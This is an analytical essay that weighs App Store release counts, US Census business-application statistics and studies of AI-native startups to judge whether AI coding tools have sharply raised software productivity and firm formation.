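Apple opened the App Store in 2008, and the number of new apps per year peaked in 2016. By 2024 that number had fallen 48%, according to Sensor Tower data in The Information. *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*, by Sensor Tower's rival Appfigures, attributes the decline to crowded categories, which made new apps hard to find and led many would-be developers to decide they were unlikely to succeed.

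| Period | New apps, Sensor Tower | New apps, Appfigures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 890,000 | over 1 million |
| 2018 | – | 474,000 |
| 2020 | – | 491,000 |
| 2022 | 420,000 | 434,000 |
| 2023 | – | 424,000 |
| 2024 | about 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | 600,000 | 557,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 560,000 | – |

(Sensor Tower's 2024 figure follows from its growth rate for 2025.)

Programmers presumably didn't become half as productive between 2016 and 2024. The number of new apps depends on whether people expect an app to make money, as well as on how long it takes to build. Appfigures thinks these expectations also changed in 2025. TikTok and Instagram had shown small teams that they could reach millions of people without buying ads, and subscriptions had started to bring small developers a steady income. These changes may explain part of the growth in 2025, but they were gradual, so they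 are unlikely to have doubled releases within a year.

The two companies' figures for 2025 probably differ because Appfigures published its count in early December. If apps had kept coming out at the same rate through the end of the year, its 557,000 would have become about 600,000, which is Sensor Tower's figure. Growth over 2024 would then be 34% instead of the 24% that Appfigures reported. Sensor Tower's own growth rate is usually given as 30%, although *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, from The Decoder, uses Sensor Tower data and gives 24% for the full year. The publication date can't explain the difference for 2016, but the two companies may differ in how they treat apps that Apple later removed.

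Sensor Tower and Appfigures agree much more closely about the first quarter of 2026. Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier. Appfigures estimated the increase at 80%, according to Digital Today (2026). Some reports, including MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026), give a lower figure of 60%, but that was Appfigures' estimate for Apple's and Google's stores combined.

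Growth kept speeding up, reaching 60% in December 2025 according to The Decoder. Sensor Tower's total for the first half of 2026, minus its first-quarter total, gives about 324,000 new apps in the second quarter, roughly 2.1 times as many as a year earlier. Judge read the iPhone series as flat in 2025, and it was still nearly flat in the first quarter of that year, at about 42,700 new apps a month compared with an average of 38,500 in 2024.

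The newest of these counts ends in June 2026. According to TechSpot (2026), the store was then on course for more than a million new apps in 2026. That would be far more than Sensor Tower counted for 2016, but perhaps only slightly more than Appfigures did. So after a year and a half of coding agents, people were releasing somewhat more apps than they had written by hand during the boom a decade earlier.

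In the first half of 2026, new apps appeared at about 2.4 times the 2024 rate. By the formula used earlier, a tenfold gain for 16% of app makers would produce that increase if nobody new had started making apps, but many people had.

### Four stores compared

Demirer and colleagues tracked new software after its release in four stores. They used weekly snapshots of the App Store and Google Play, the main store for Android phones, and daily snapshots of the Chrome Web Store, which offers extensions for Google's browser. They also collected their own data on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

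The old snapshots are needed because apps are always disappearing from stores. A count based on today's catalogue would miss the apps that have since disappeared and so exaggerate growth, just as GitHub's search exaggerates growth in new repositories.

The researchers added up how much people used each month's new apps in the first three months after release. Apple doesn't publish download numbers, so for iPhone apps they counted ratings instead.

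| Store | New items a month before | New items a month by spring 2026 | Total early use of new items | Share with a tiny audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | Roughly stable from 2024 to 2025 | Under 10 ratings: 79%, rising to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | Roughly stable from 2024 to 2025 | Up to 100 downloads: a smaller rise |
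| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | Falling, as it was before | Under 10 downloads: 18%, rising to 31% |
| SourceForge | – | no acceleration | not reported | not reported |

The Chrome increase began in 2024, which is a little early for coding agents to explain it. Demirer and colleagues suggest that browser extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have helped. They also suggest that SourceForge's developers use AI less, which is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

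Google Play's recovery followed a long decline from over 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020. The strength of the recovery is uncertain. Appfigures reported that launches in April 2026 were up 89% from a year earlier on Apple's store and 104% on the two stores combined, which implies that Android launches more than doubled. But the rise from 42,000 to 60,000 is only 43%. Google removes far more apps than the other stores do, so any count of Android apps is sensitive to how often someone takes a snapshot of the store.

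Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that use did not rise in any of the four stores, but they report results on use for only three. Those results also mostly compare 2024 with 2025. New apps need three months to collect ratings and the snapshots stop in May 2026, so the last month with complete data is about February, before most of the boom. Demirer and colleagues found that when about 30% more iPhone apps came out in 2025, the new apps as a group didn't attract more ratings.

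Whole-store figures for 2026 support the same conclusion but are less specific because they include old apps. Sensor Tower estimates that App Store downloads rose 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion.

### Did more apps find an audience?

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps did little for users. They consider three ways in which users could have gained:

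1. Some of the new apps could have been big hits. Total use would then have risen.
2. Many niche apps could each have found a small audience. Those audiences would also have added up to higher total use.
3. People could have switched to apps that suited them better, without using more apps overall. The new apps would then have attracted at least a modest number of users each, but the share with hardly any users went up.

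They say that their data rule out all three. The first part is convincing, at least for hits that take off within three months. But the third depends on the share of new apps that are good, while somebody looking for a good app cares about the number. If a store goes from 100 new apps with 21 worth having to 200 with 28 worth having, the share drops from 21% to 14%, but users have more good apps to choose from.

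Multiplying the shares by the number of new apps gives a rough idea of what happened. On the App Store, the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so the number of such apps would have fallen unless total releases grew by at least half. Here are the shares applied to Sensor Tower's counts:

| Period | New iPhone apps a month | Share with at least 10 ratings | Number with at least 10 ratings |
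| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | 42,700 | 21% | 9,000 |
| December 2025 | about 61,500 | 14% | 8,600 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 78,600 | 14%, if it stayed the same | 11,000 |

The December row assumes that December 2024 was an average month for that year. The shares are rounded, so the difference between 9,000 and 8,600 is not meaningful. The last row is less certain, because the share may have kept falling as releases accelerated. If it had fallen to 11.4%, the number would still be 9,000.

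The number of new iPhone apps that found an audience stayed about the same in 2025 and may have risen by around a fifth in early 2026. Even if it did, only about 2,000 of the 36,000 additional apps a month found an audience, or 6%, compared with 21% of the apps released a year earlier.

The result for Chrome is more favorable, because the number of new extensions with at least ten downloads very likely rose. Their share of new extensions fell from 82% to 69%, but growth of more than 19% in monthly releases over the same period would have outweighed that drop. Releases grew from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. Ten downloads is a low bar, though, since a developer can reach it with the help of a few colleagues.

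These numbers also weaken the second part of the argument. Suppose a month's new apps collect a million ratings, most of which go to a few hits. If another 2,000 apps get 30 ratings each, they add 60,000, or 6%. One hit more or fewer could easily hide an increase that small. So total use could stay flat even if the number of useful niche apps rose modestly.

Demirer and colleagues are right that users had no large gain by early 2026. But their data can't rule out a small one.

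### Low quality or limited attention

Most of the additional apps have few users. They may not be very good, or people may not have found them. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell which.

The low-quality explanation fits the shares well. If 9,000 apps a month had still found an audience, as they used to, and none of the additional apps had, the share with at least ten ratings would have been about 15% in December 2025. The measured share was 14%. AI may make it easy to produce an app that Apple will accept without making it easy to test the app, polish it and adapt it to what users want. That would be another case of attenuation, this time after release. People may also be using AI for projects that nobody would have bothered with when they took months.

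TechSpot describes most of the new apps as low quality and mentions complaints about clones of established apps and apps that don't work as advertised. It also uses the flat downloads as evidence that people don't want these apps, but downloads would be flat whether the apps were low quality or people just didn't want them.

The reviewers at MacStories had a different impression. Developers had been sending them far more apps since late 2025, and the reviewers had expected quality to drop, but the mix of good and bad was about the same as before. They said that what they had seen so far "isn't slop". Their impression is useful because they look at a lot of apps. But developers who write to a review site probably care more about their apps than most, and the reviewers acknowledged that their sample might be unusual.

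Limited attention could produce the same numbers. People have only so much time for their phones, and search results and recommendation lists don't get longer when more apps come out. If good new apps take users from other new apps, the total stays flat and more apps fall below any given threshold.

One way to separate the two explanations would be to compare the earlier and latest apps of developers who were already releasing apps before 2025. Their latest apps should be doing worse if the problem is attention, but about as well as ever if the problem is a flood of poor apps from other people. The snapshots make this comparison possible because they record which account published each app. They also include average star ratings, but those are of little use for an app with only five ratings.

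### Ratings, money and value

The number of ratings is also a poor measure of how much an app is worth to its users. The Star reports that Marco Pérez, a software engineer, used AI to make a news app, InfoDrizzle, which had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. Even if all of those downloads had come in the first three months, at least one in 130 people would have had to rate the app for it to reach ten ratings. Otherwise, Demirer and colleagues would have put it in the same group as an app that nobody had opened.

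The threshold also misses apps that only a few people find valuable. Pérez made InfoDrizzle because he wanted all his news in one place, and it would have been valuable to him even if nobody else used it. But a download doesn't show that anybody kept using the app. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, described some vibe-coded apps as "stuff that somebody might use once".

Spending is a stricter test than downloads, and it has risen more. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports from Sensor Tower's data that worldwide revenue from apps other than games was $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 14.6% higher than a year earlier. Games revenue fell 4.5%, to $19.2 billion, so the total grew by about 5%. But generative AI apps contributed most to the growth, which shows that people will pay to use AI on their phones, not that they will pay for apps made with AI.

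Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said that the App Store's performance from July to September 2026 was "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). If the record number of apps from the spring had been earning much, some of that money should have shown up by then. However, weak game sales were pulling the total down, and so were court rulings that had forced Apple to open up its stores. Many vibe-coded apps may also rely on ads, which are easier to set up than in-app purchases, and Apple takes no share of the ad money.

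### Submissions, reviews and Apple's rules

Some of the most dramatic figures about the App Store measure submissions rather than new apps. Apple said at its developer conference in June 2026 that it was receiving over 1,000 apps an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). That would come to almost 9 million a year, about eight times the rate at which new apps were appearing. Submissions can include updates, which Apple also reviews, and rejected apps that developers submit again.

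In the spring, Apple said it had processed more than 200,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks. About 18,000 new apps a week appeared in the first quarter, so they made up roughly 9% of what Apple reviewed. Counts of new apps could therefore miss large productivity gains. MacStories thought that experienced developers were updating their existing apps faster and releasing new ones more often. Comparing the number of updates with the number in the same weeks of 2024 would show whether updates have generally sped up.

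A person at Apple has to look at each submission, so review could become the next bottleneck. Developers complained of longer waits, and one said in March that an app had been waiting for about a month. Apple denied a general slowdown. It said that reviews, done with some help from AI, took 1.5 days on average and that 90% were completed within 48 hours (9to5Mac, *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*, 2026). If those figures are right, delays can't have had much effect on the quarterly counts.

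Apple's rejections and removals could have a larger effect. Rejected apps never enter the count, so a stricter policy would lower it even if people were building as much as before. An app that Apple accepts and then removes after a month counts as new, but it has little time to collect ratings. If clones and scams have become more common, removals may explain part of the rise in apps with tiny audiences.

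Around March 2026, Apple also removed, or blocked updates to, several apps that build other apps, including Replit and Anything. Apple objected that these apps can generate and run code that changes their own main purpose, which its rules forbid. The rules allow people to submit apps they wrote with AI, and new releases kept rising that spring. Apple's action could have raised or lowered the count of new apps. Some people may have given up on making an app, while others may have submitted to the store a small program that they would otherwise have run inside one of these tools.

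### More makers, or more from each maker

It is unclear how much of the boom came from people who couldn't program before. TechSpot writes that people with little or no coding experience are driving it, but the newspaper report it summarizes doesn't count them, and that report's main example, Pérez, was already a software engineer who had never made a phone app. MacStories saw both more first-time developers and more releases from experienced ones.

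Who made the additional apps makes a big difference to the tenfold claim. In the first quarter of 2026, about 36,000 more iPhone apps came out each month than a year earlier. If people who could not have made an app without AI made none of these additional apps, everybody else released 84% more apps than the year before. If they made half, everybody else released 42% more, and if they made all of them, everybody else released no more than before.

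So even if beginners had made none of the additional apps, the average multiplier for new apps among people who would have released apps anyway would be only 1.84, or about 2.1 in the second quarter. This could be too low for developers who mostly used AI to improve their existing apps, and too high for those who released several small apps instead of one large one.

The difference also matters to employers, because apps made by beginners don't show that a company's own programmers have become faster. Those programmers may just face more competition.

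Even so, the arrival of beginners is an important effect of AI, and it may matter more than a moderate speed-up for professionals. Someone who knows what a small business or a hobby club needs can now try to build it without hiring anyone. Use stayed flat, which suggests that few of these attempts had found many users by early 2026, but some may have been meant for only a handful of people.

An analyst could use store records to group new apps by the age of the account that published them, which would show how many came from new makers and how many from established ones. This would not show who could program, because an engineer like Pérez would count as a new maker. He spent seven weeks on his first app, including two getting it ready for the store. His second app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and had 20,000 downloads.

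## New business applications in the United States

People can release an app without starting a company, and most companies never make an app, so the predicted surge in new firms has to be tested separately. The usual measure is the U.S. Census Bureau's monthly count of business applications, which are requests for a tax number. The bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of November 12, 2026 reports 501,609 applications for October. The bureau expects 27,867 of them, about 5.6%, to become businesses with paid employees within four quarters.

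### How AI could lead to more firms

If AI makes software products cheaper to build, the increase in business applications should be largest in software and other digital businesses. It should also have sped up after coding agents arrived in 2025, and some of the new firms should later hire employees.

If AI makes administration cheaper, business applications would rise in every industry, mostly from people who work alone. A roofer and a wedding photographer both need a website, contracts and bookkeeping, and AI can do a first draft of each. Comparing industries that use a lot of AI with those that use little would understate this effect, because both groups would benefit.

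AI could also increase applications by causing people to lose their jobs or quit. A laid-off copywriter who registers as a freelancer adds one application without having become more productive. If layoffs are behind the applications, applications should rise after layoffs do. Some founders also start companies to sell AI products, which they might do even if AI didn't make their own programmers any faster.

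Gusto, a payroll company, surveyed 1,051 founders (Terrazas 2026, *2026 New Business Formation*). Of those who started a business in 2025, 60% had used AI to help launch it. That could fit any of these explanations, and it doesn't show how many would have started one without AI.

### What the Census Bureau counts

A US business needs an employer identification number to pay payroll taxes. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) explains that partnerships and incorporated businesses need one even if they have no employees, and that many self-employed people get one to open a business bank account. The Census Bureau receives the applications for these numbers from the tax authority, removes those for estates, trusts and some other purposes, and uses the rest as the headline count of business applications.

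The bureau also publishes counts of applicants who are more likely to hire. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) gives the definitions and that month's numbers:

| Series | June 2026 | Who is in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All business applications | 531,423 | Everyone left after the exclusions |
| High-propensity (likely employers) | 149,714 | Corporations, applicants who say they are hiring or name a first payday, and certain industries such as restaurants and health care |
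| Planned wages | 35,695 | Applicants who name a first payday |

An applicant can therefore count as a likely employer because of their industry alone, without any plan to hire.

The U.S. Census Bureau finds out which applicants hired employees by linking their applications to payroll tax records, which takes years. Its *Business Formations Within Four Quarters* has actual counts only for applications made through December 2023. For later months, the bureau uses a statistical model to estimate each applicant's chance of becoming an employer.

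The U.S. Census Bureau also changed its definition of a likely employer in February 2026. After reviewing which applicants tend to hire, it removed internet sellers from all years of the high-propensity and corporate series, according to *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). The bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) had reported 81,014 applications from corporations for November 2025, but the revised figure in its *Business Applications from Corporations* is 43,555. Comparing an old release with a new one would therefore show a false drop.

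### Before and after ChatGPT

The table shows monthly averages. The application figures come from annual totals in Founder Reports' *How Many Businesses Are Started Each Year?* and, for 2025, from the same Census data republished by Roam, which sells software for remote teams. The figures for new employers come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, which joins actual counts to projections.

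| Year | Applications a month | New employers a month | Share that become employers within four quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 207,000 | 35,800 | 17.3% |
| 2019 | 292,000 | 23,400 | 8.0% |
| 2020 | 363,000 | 22,400 | 6.2% |
| 2021 | 449,000 | 26,400 | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 422,000 | 24,800 | 5.9% |
| 2023 | 456,000 | 24,300 | 5.3% |
| 2024 | 435,000 | 24,100 (projected) | 5.5% |
| 2025 | 473,000 | 24,600 (projected) | 5.2% |
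| January to October 2026 | 523,000 | 28,200 (projected) | 5.4% |

(The 2026 figure for applications follows from the average for January 2025 to October 2026 in Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*.)

Business applications rose 45% between 2019 and 2022 and another 24% from 2022 to 2026. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so 56% of the increase since 2019 came before it. Newman and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, were already describing a record year in 2021.

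Growth then nearly stopped. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, applications were only 3% above their 2022 level. Most of the later increase came in 2025 and 2026, a timing that fits coding agents better than chatbots. Growth may be slowing again. The 501,609 applications in October 2026 were less than 1% above the 498,416 that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications* gives for October 2025.

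The number of new employers has changed much less. It fell by about a third between 2005 and 2019 while applications rose 41%, and AI can't have had much to do with that. Even the number projected for 2026 is a fifth below the 2005 level.

The pandemic boom shows how poorly applications predict hiring. In 2021, total applications were 54% higher than in 2019 and likely-employer applications, as then defined, were 40% higher, but only 13% more applicants hired someone within a year. Applications rose by about 158,000 a month, while the number of new employers rose by only 3,000, or 1.9% of that increase.

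In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, business applications were 8% higher than in 2022, but the number that led to a new employer was 2% lower. Both figures are based on actual counts.

### Are more founders hiring in 2026?

The projections for 2026 are more encouraging, at 15% above 2025. There are several reasons not to rely on them yet.

The U.S. Census Bureau has recently cut its projections by about that much. The January 2026 edition of its *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters* projected 30,438 new employers from the applications of December 2025. The current figure is 26,395. The combined projection for August to December 2025 has fallen by 14%. If the 2026 projections fell by the same percentage, they would average about 24,200 a month, almost exactly the 2024 level. A cut that large may not happen again, because the 2026 projections already reflect the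 changes from the bureau's annual update early in the year. But they have been drifting down too. The bureau first projected 29,741 for June and now projects 28,798.

The number of applicants with a planned date for paying wages has fallen 11%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications with Planned Wages* shows 38,257 in November 2025, and Duprey reports 34,131 for October 2026. But the projected number of employers rose 2% over the same months.

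The model relies on how past applicants behaved. If AI now lets founders manage without their first employee, applicants will hire less often than past applicants with similar forms did, and the projections will be too high. The bureau added a year of actual counts in November 2026. If it continues at that rate, the actual counts for 2025 applicants will arrive in late 2028.

The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, is more optimistic and expects the rise in applications since early 2025 to produce new businesses. It bases this on its finding that applications had usually moved together with the number of new private workplaces that employ people, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts. But its workplace data end in the second quarter of 2025, before most of the rise, and a new workplace can be a branch of an old company. The long decline in the share of applicants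 who hire is another reason for doubt.

Reports seem to differ on whether applications from likely employers are increasing. According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), the Nasdaq Economic Institute found that applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while those from likely employers were largely flat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the Bank of America Institute found a 15.1% rise in applications from likely employers in the year to January 2026.

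The choice of months probably explains much of the difference. Total applications were unusually low in January 2025, at 385,555, which was 11% below the 2024 average. They may also have been unusually high in January 2026. The tax authority's online application system was down from December 30 to January 5, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, December 2025* (2026), so some people who would have applied in December must have waited until January. The low January 2025 figure also exaggerates the growth in one-person firms. Total applications in October 2026 were 30% above January 2025 but only 15% above the 2024 average.

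### The Citadel Securities analysis

The trading firm Citadel Securities argued in a July 2026 note to institutional clients, *AI-merican Exceptionalism* (Flight, 2026), that AI was driving a boom. The firm wrote that new business formation was up 24% since the launch of ChatGPT and that the sectors most exposed to AI had some of the strongest growth.

The 24% figure is for applications. The number of new employers rose by about 17% from November 2022 to May 2026, and the May 2026 figure is a projection that may still be revised down.

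The measured growth also depends on the base period. Flight starts the comparison at ChatGPT's launch, when applications had fallen from their 2021 peak. The average for 2026 is 24% above the 2022 average but only 16% above the 2021 average. The choice of end month makes an even larger difference, since applications were 36% above the 2022 average in July 2026 but only 19% above it in October.

Flight took the chart of sectors from Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, a preliminary paper that compares October 2022 with March 2026. By March, applications in its 19 sectors had risen by only 14%. The Census Bureau's June figures make it possible to extend the comparison by three months:

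| | October 2022 to March 2026 | October 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in applications, all 19 sectors | 14% | 24% |
| Share of the increase from professional services | 41% | 31% |
| Share from retail | 12% | 28% |
| Share from the nine sectors with positive AI exposure scores | 70% | 51% |

Sectors exposed to AI accounted for most of the increase in the figures to March, but barely half in the figures to June. The difference is mainly due to retail, which has an exposure score close to zero. Retail applications fell 30% in February 2026 alone and had recovered most of that loss by June. Williams (2026), of the US government's Office of Advocacy for small business, found that retail accounted for 65.3% of the rise in applications in 2025 over the 2021 to 2024 average.

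The exposure scores come from an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. It rates occupations by how much their tasks overlap with what AI can do, then averages the ratings for each industry. The index predates ChatGPT, so the boom can't have influenced it, but it doesn't measure whether anyone in an industry uses AI. Applications rose 6.7% in finance, which has the highest score, and 7.1% in construction, which has one of the lowest.

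Across the 19 sectors, one additional point of exposure was associated with 15 percentage points more growth in applications. One small sector, management of companies, strongly influences this result. Its applications nearly doubled, but only from 3,200 a month to 6,300. Without that sector, the estimate falls to about 10 percentage points, which is still statistically significant.

The comparison group is mostly sectors such as farming, transport and construction. Applications in transport fell 10%. A slump in trucking would steepen the slope, as would a boom in consulting, and the chart alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

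Flight also estimated how many people the new firms would hire by multiplying applications by the number of employees at a typical startup raising its first investment. That number had fallen from five to four. With 24% more applications, implied hiring is 99% of its earlier level, though Flight's own series shows it slightly above that level. The method treats every applicant as a venture-funded startup, so October's applications alone would imply two million jobs. Total US payrolls grew by about 0.9 million in the whole year to October 2026.

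### Comparing exposed and unexposed industries

In Gallacher's monthly analysis, which is more informative than the chart, applications in more and less exposed sectors followed similar trends before ChatGPT. They diverged briefly in early 2023, came back together, and then diverged persistently. From May 2024 on, the gap is statistically significant in every month and keeps growing. A one-off slump in one sector wouldn't easily produce that pattern. But the lasting gap opened before coding agents were available, so cheaper software can't be the whole explanation.

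Gallacher's other checks are mixed:

- With the economy split into 83 finer industries, exposure has no clear relationship with growth unless the larger industries get more weight.
- States with more exposed industries had no detectable increase.
- Averaging over the whole period after ChatGPT gives an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Gallacher attributes this to the weak early months.

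Remote work is a bigger problem, because the industries most exposed to AI are also the ones where people can work from home. The correlation across the 19 sectors is 0.91. When Gallacher included both measures for more narrowly defined industries, suitability for remote work strongly predicted growth, while the estimate for AI exposure turned negative and was no longer statistically significant. Gallacher argues that remote work is almost a by-product of the same kind of job and shouldn't count as a separate cause. That may be right, but these data can't show that AI caused the growth.

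Gallacher also reports that exposed sectors gained more new employers, and takes this as evidence that the growth isn't just speculative filings. That argument doesn't work, because the Census Bureau hadn't yet published actual counts for anyone who applied after 2022. The later figures were projections from the application forms, so they largely repeat the same information. (The paper also misreads the abbreviation CBA as "corrected" applications, when the series counts applications from corporations.)

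Bena and colleagues measured industries' exposure to AI by what people used it for. They matched the tasks in conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2024 to occupations and then to industries, and compared industries above and below the median exposure. Using the Census series up to April 2025, they found that applications grew 3.8% more in the more exposed industries after August 2022, when the first popular image generators came out. The difference was 5.5% for corporations.

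Those effects are small, and most of the recent surge came after the data end. But Bena and colleagues also used Data Axle, a commercial database of US workplaces that identifies new firms from directories, state registrations, phone connections and similar records. In that database, the number of new firms rose over 20% more in exposed industries between 2020 and 2024.

This is the best evidence that AI has led to more firms, because it doesn't depend on tax-number requests or the bureau's projections. It still has the remote-work problem, and its earliest years fall in the pandemic. More than half of the narrowly defined industries had no measured exposure, so the comparison is between those with some recorded use of Claude and those with none.

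Some of the additional firms exist because AI is a new thing to sell. Among startups founded since 2023 whose websites gave Bena and colleagues enough information to classify them, 42.8% offered products or services that depend on generative AI. Demand for those products could raise the number of firms even if AI did not make programmers more productive.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found a smaller increase. They studied the kind of high-growth startup that might attract venture capital, and compared markets, each an industry in one state, by how exposed their workers' tasks were to generative AI. After ChatGPT came out, more exposed markets had 6% more new startups. The new firms were smaller, and existing startups shed staff, so total employment hardly changed. This is compatible with the results of Bena and colleagues, who found a 7% increase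 in employment, but only for new firms.

Bena and colleagues cite a 2025 study of China by Cai and coauthors, who divided the country into squares of about 5 square kilometres. After ChatGPT's release, registrations of small firms rose in squares where someone had filed an AI patent before 2020. That makes a purely American cause, such as US tax rules, less likely to be the full explanation. But places with AI patents tend to be technology centres, which might have gained more firms anyway.

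None of these studies can show how long the additional firms last. Gallacher notes that research on survival will need confidential Census records that follow each firm after it starts.

### Other explanations

The pandemic and remote work are good explanations for the jump in 2020 and 2021, and for why applications never returned to their old level. Roam argues that remote work is still driving the boom. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though Gallacher's results for more narrowly defined industries give the argument some support. Remote work doesn't easily explain why growth resumed in 2025, five years after people began working from home.

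Side businesses probably account for much of the recent growth. Retail's large share of the 2025 increase and the weak growth in businesses likely to hire both fit with people selling things online. AI may have helped them by writing product descriptions and answering customers. In that case, the growth would come from cheaper administration and have little to do with how fast programmers work.

Nasdaq found that nearly half of the growth in one-person applications came from industries with high AI adoption, such as technology, finance and professional services. It is hard to say whether applications grew faster there than in other industries without knowing what share those industries had to begin with.

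Layoffs are harder to assess. Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries tended to come from employers that were expanding, and that they apparently took no pay cut when they left. This is evidence against AI having pushed them out. However, the sample covers only founders with LinkedIn profiles and companies listed in a startup database. They are a small and unusual part of the half a million applicants a month, and wouldn't normally include, for example, a laid-off copywriter.

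Duprey suggests that people with jobs are building a backup income because they feel insecure. Unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026, but a consumer confidence index had fallen from 53.6 to 48.0 in a year. Duprey nonetheless calls AI the most likely cause of the boom, without comparing industries or testing other explanations. Cheap AI tools and worry about the economy could easily both contribute, since a nervous employee is more likely to try a business that costs little to start.

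Tax rules can also change the number of applications without changing how much business people do. If a new reporting requirement led online sellers to register shops they already ran, applications would rise without any increase in hiring. This could help explain the growth in retail, but not the 58% growth in professional services between October 2022 and June 2026.

The number of applications is also higher than the number of founders, because one person can register several companies. Some applications come from freelancers incorporating a business they already run. In May 2019 the tax authority began requiring a personal tax number on each form, which stopped companies from using one employer number to request more. That should have reduced, but not eliminated, multiple registrations before the boom began.

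### How much of the increase is software

Few of the applications come from software firms. The information sector, which includes software publishers along with film and telecommunications companies, made 12,999 of June's 531,423 applications, or 2.4%. The sector's applications were up 59% from October 2022, but that rise made up only about 5% of the total increase.

Many programmers who start a business would fall under professional services instead, along with lawyers, accountants and consultants. Even if programmers filed every additional application in both sectors, those applications would account for only 36% of the total increase. In that case, programmers would be founding many more firms than before, but the two sectors' combined applications would still be only 1.6 times their level before ChatGPT.

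## Small startups and AI laboratories that rely on AI

Few of the people who apply for a US tax number are building software, so counts of applications can't measure how much AI helps a team of programmers. If AI makes programmers much more productive anywhere, the effect should be easiest to find in firms that have organized their work around it.

People in the industry expect a lot from such firms. Gupta and colleagues quote Sam Altman describing a betting pool among technology executives on when the first one-person, billion-dollar company will appear. In March 2025 Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, said that AI had written 95% of the code at a quarter of the startups in its winter batch.

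Neither statement measures productivity. A valuation depends on what investors expect, and someone with no employees can still pay contractors. Even if one person won the bet, that would show very little about other companies. Anthropic later reached a share of AI-written code similar to the 95%, but estimated productivity gains far below tenfold.

### Smaller teams

Whole cohorts of startups are more informative than lists of winners. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared "AI-native" startups, those built around AI, with other startups from the same industry and cohort. They used Y Combinator batches from winter 2020 to fall 2024, along with US startups that closed their first venture financing in those years. The data end one batch before the batch described in the 95% claim.

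The AI-native startups had 25% fewer employees. But engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff, so they employed only about 15% fewer engineers (0.75 × 1.13 = 0.85). They had about 36% fewer entry-level workers and 36% fewer managers.

Investors valued the two kinds of startup about equally, which makes the AI-native ones worth 1.33 times as much per employee and 1.18 times as much per engineer. Some of that difference could reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI. Kim and Koning also found that one of the main ways these startups keep their teams small is by building AI into what they sell. A firm that sells automated bookkeeping needs fewer bookkeepers, even if its programmers are no faster.

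Bena and colleagues compared startups at the end of their founding year and found the same 25% gap in staff between industries more and less exposed to AI. A tenfold productivity gain across the whole firm would let a startup do the same work with 90% fewer people.

Even the 25% may overstate how much leaner startups have become, because AI also changes who starts one. Suppose 100 startups have eight employees each, and cheap AI tools lead to another 20 with one employee each. Average size falls 15%, from 8 to 6.8, although none of the original startups has changed. Something like this may have happened in China. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), the study that compared small squares of the country, found that squares with more AI patents gained small firms after ChatGPT came out, while fewer large ones started up there.

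Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by following 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They estimated what share of each startup's tasks generative AI could affect. A startup with a share of 100% would have cut its staff by 8% compared with one that AI couldn't affect. The average share was 31%, so the average startup cut its staff by about 2.5%. The cuts were largest where a founder could code or had studied computer science, which suggests that technical founders get more out of the tools.

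### Revenue per employee

Among the startups that Gupta and colleagues could match to GitHub, about a fifth of the total, greater exposure to AI was associated with a 64% increase in code contributions. If that figure also describes a startup with a share of 100%, the average startup's increase would be about 20%. More exposed startups were also 20% more likely to be in the top quarter for sales per employee. If 25% of them would have been there anyway, the increase brings that to 30%. This improvement makes a modest gain in output per person more plausible, but it doesn't show how much sales per employee rose, and sales per employee can rise without anyone becoming more productive.

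The averages in the same data give a realistic starting point for an example. The average startup had 11 employees and annual sales of $686,000, or about $62,000 per employee. Now suppose that it makes three changes, one after another:

| Change | Sales | Employees | Sales per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $686,000 | 11 | $62,000 |
| Four employees become contractors and do the same work | $686,000 | 7 | $98,000 |
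| The startup adds an AI feature, charges customers $300,000 for it and pays all of that to the company that runs the model | $986,000 | 7 | $141,000 |
| It spends $200,000 of its investors' money on advertising, which brings in $100,000 of sales | $1,086,000 | 7 | $155,000 |

Sales per employee are now 2.5 times as high, but the same 11 people are still working the same hours, and the advertising has left the startup $100,000 worse off. Subtracting the model costs and the advertising leaves $586,000, or about $53,000 per employee, 15% less than before.

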